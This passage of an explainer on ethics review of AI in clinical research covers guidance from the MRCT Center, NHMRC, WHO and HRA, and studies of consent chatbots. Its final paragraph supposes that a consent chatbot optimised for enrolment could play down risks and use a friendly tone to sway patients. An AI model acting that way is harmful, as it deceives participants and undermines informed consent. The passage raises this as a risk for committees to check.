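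Patients can also come to depend on software that doesn't involve an implant. A patient who has relied on an app for two years to manage her insulin may have lost the habit of working out her own doses. Before the trial ends, the researchers should help her practise doing this without the app and give her a copy of her records.

### New guidance for ethics committees

Ethics committees have received several guides to AI research since mid-2025. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025) comes from a Harvard-linked research centre and WCG, a company that runs ethics boards. It gives committees a structured way to examine bias, the identifiability of data, human oversight and *adaptive learning*, where a model keeps changing as it receives new data. Adaptive learning is especially difficult to review because the software may behave differently after the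 committee approves it. A committee could require the researchers to use one fixed version throughout the trial or to seek approval before each significant change.

The task force behind the framework included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and drug companies, as well as ethicists and hospital staff. Their technical knowledge is useful, but committees should remember that some of these organisations have an interest in what the review requires.

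In Australia, the NHMRC's *Guide for assessing research involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes questions that make researchers explain how they use AI at every stage, from the first idea to publication. Their answers show the ethics committee uses of AI it might otherwise miss. For example, a study of a new drug may involve no medical AI but still use AI software to choose whom to invite, which could leave out people with incomplete records.

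WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (July 2026) discusses the difficulties AI creates for ethics review and makes recommendations to those involved. In Britain, the Health Research Authority's *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (updated May 2026) opens with the government's aim of economic growth. Clear guidance can make review both faster and better, but a committee shouldn't count growth as a benefit that justifies more risk to a participant.

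Experts still disagree about how far AI needs special treatment. A panel that Nichol and colleagues consulted split evenly over whether evaluating clinical AI differs significantly from evaluating anything else in medicine. But the panel agreed that patients should understand researchers are using their data in a trial, and that others may later use it for purposes such as developing drugs.

### Letting AI explain the study

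AI may also help people understand what they are agreeing to. In *Consent-GPT*, Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) consider whether an LLM could seek patients' consent to surgery and other procedures. They point out that hospitals often give this task to junior doctors who lack the time and knowledge to do it well. It is fair to compare an LLM with these doctors, and equally fair to compare it with a research assistant recruiting patients in a crowded waiting room.

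Early tests of consent chatbots are encouraging but limited. Ziang Xiao and colleagues (2023) compared a chatbot with an ordinary consent form for online research. The chatbot improved how people read the form and made them feel more in control. Sarah Savage and colleagues tried a scripted chatbot in a large genetics study. The chatbot took less time than a conversation with staff, most users passed a quiz on the study, and the share who agreed to take part did not change significantly. The ethics board had approved every line of the script. An LLM can answer questions that a script doesn't anticipate, but no committee can read all its answers beforehand.

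Michael Waters (2025) used GPT-4 to summarise consent forms for cancer trials, and most people surveyed said the material helped them understand a trial. Self-reported understanding is weaker evidence than correct answers, so a better test would ask participants questions such as "Can the AI's advice change your treatment?" and "What happens to your data if you leave?", then compare their answers with those of people who spoke to a member of staff.

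An LLM could also be too persuasive. A company that measures its consent chatbot by how many people enrol has an incentive to make it play down the risks, and a patient who trusts its friendly tone may not notice. The ethics committee could review a sample of the conversations, including some with people who declined. It should judge the chatbot by how many people understood the study, whether or not they enrolled, and require that a person be available to anyone who would rather ask one.
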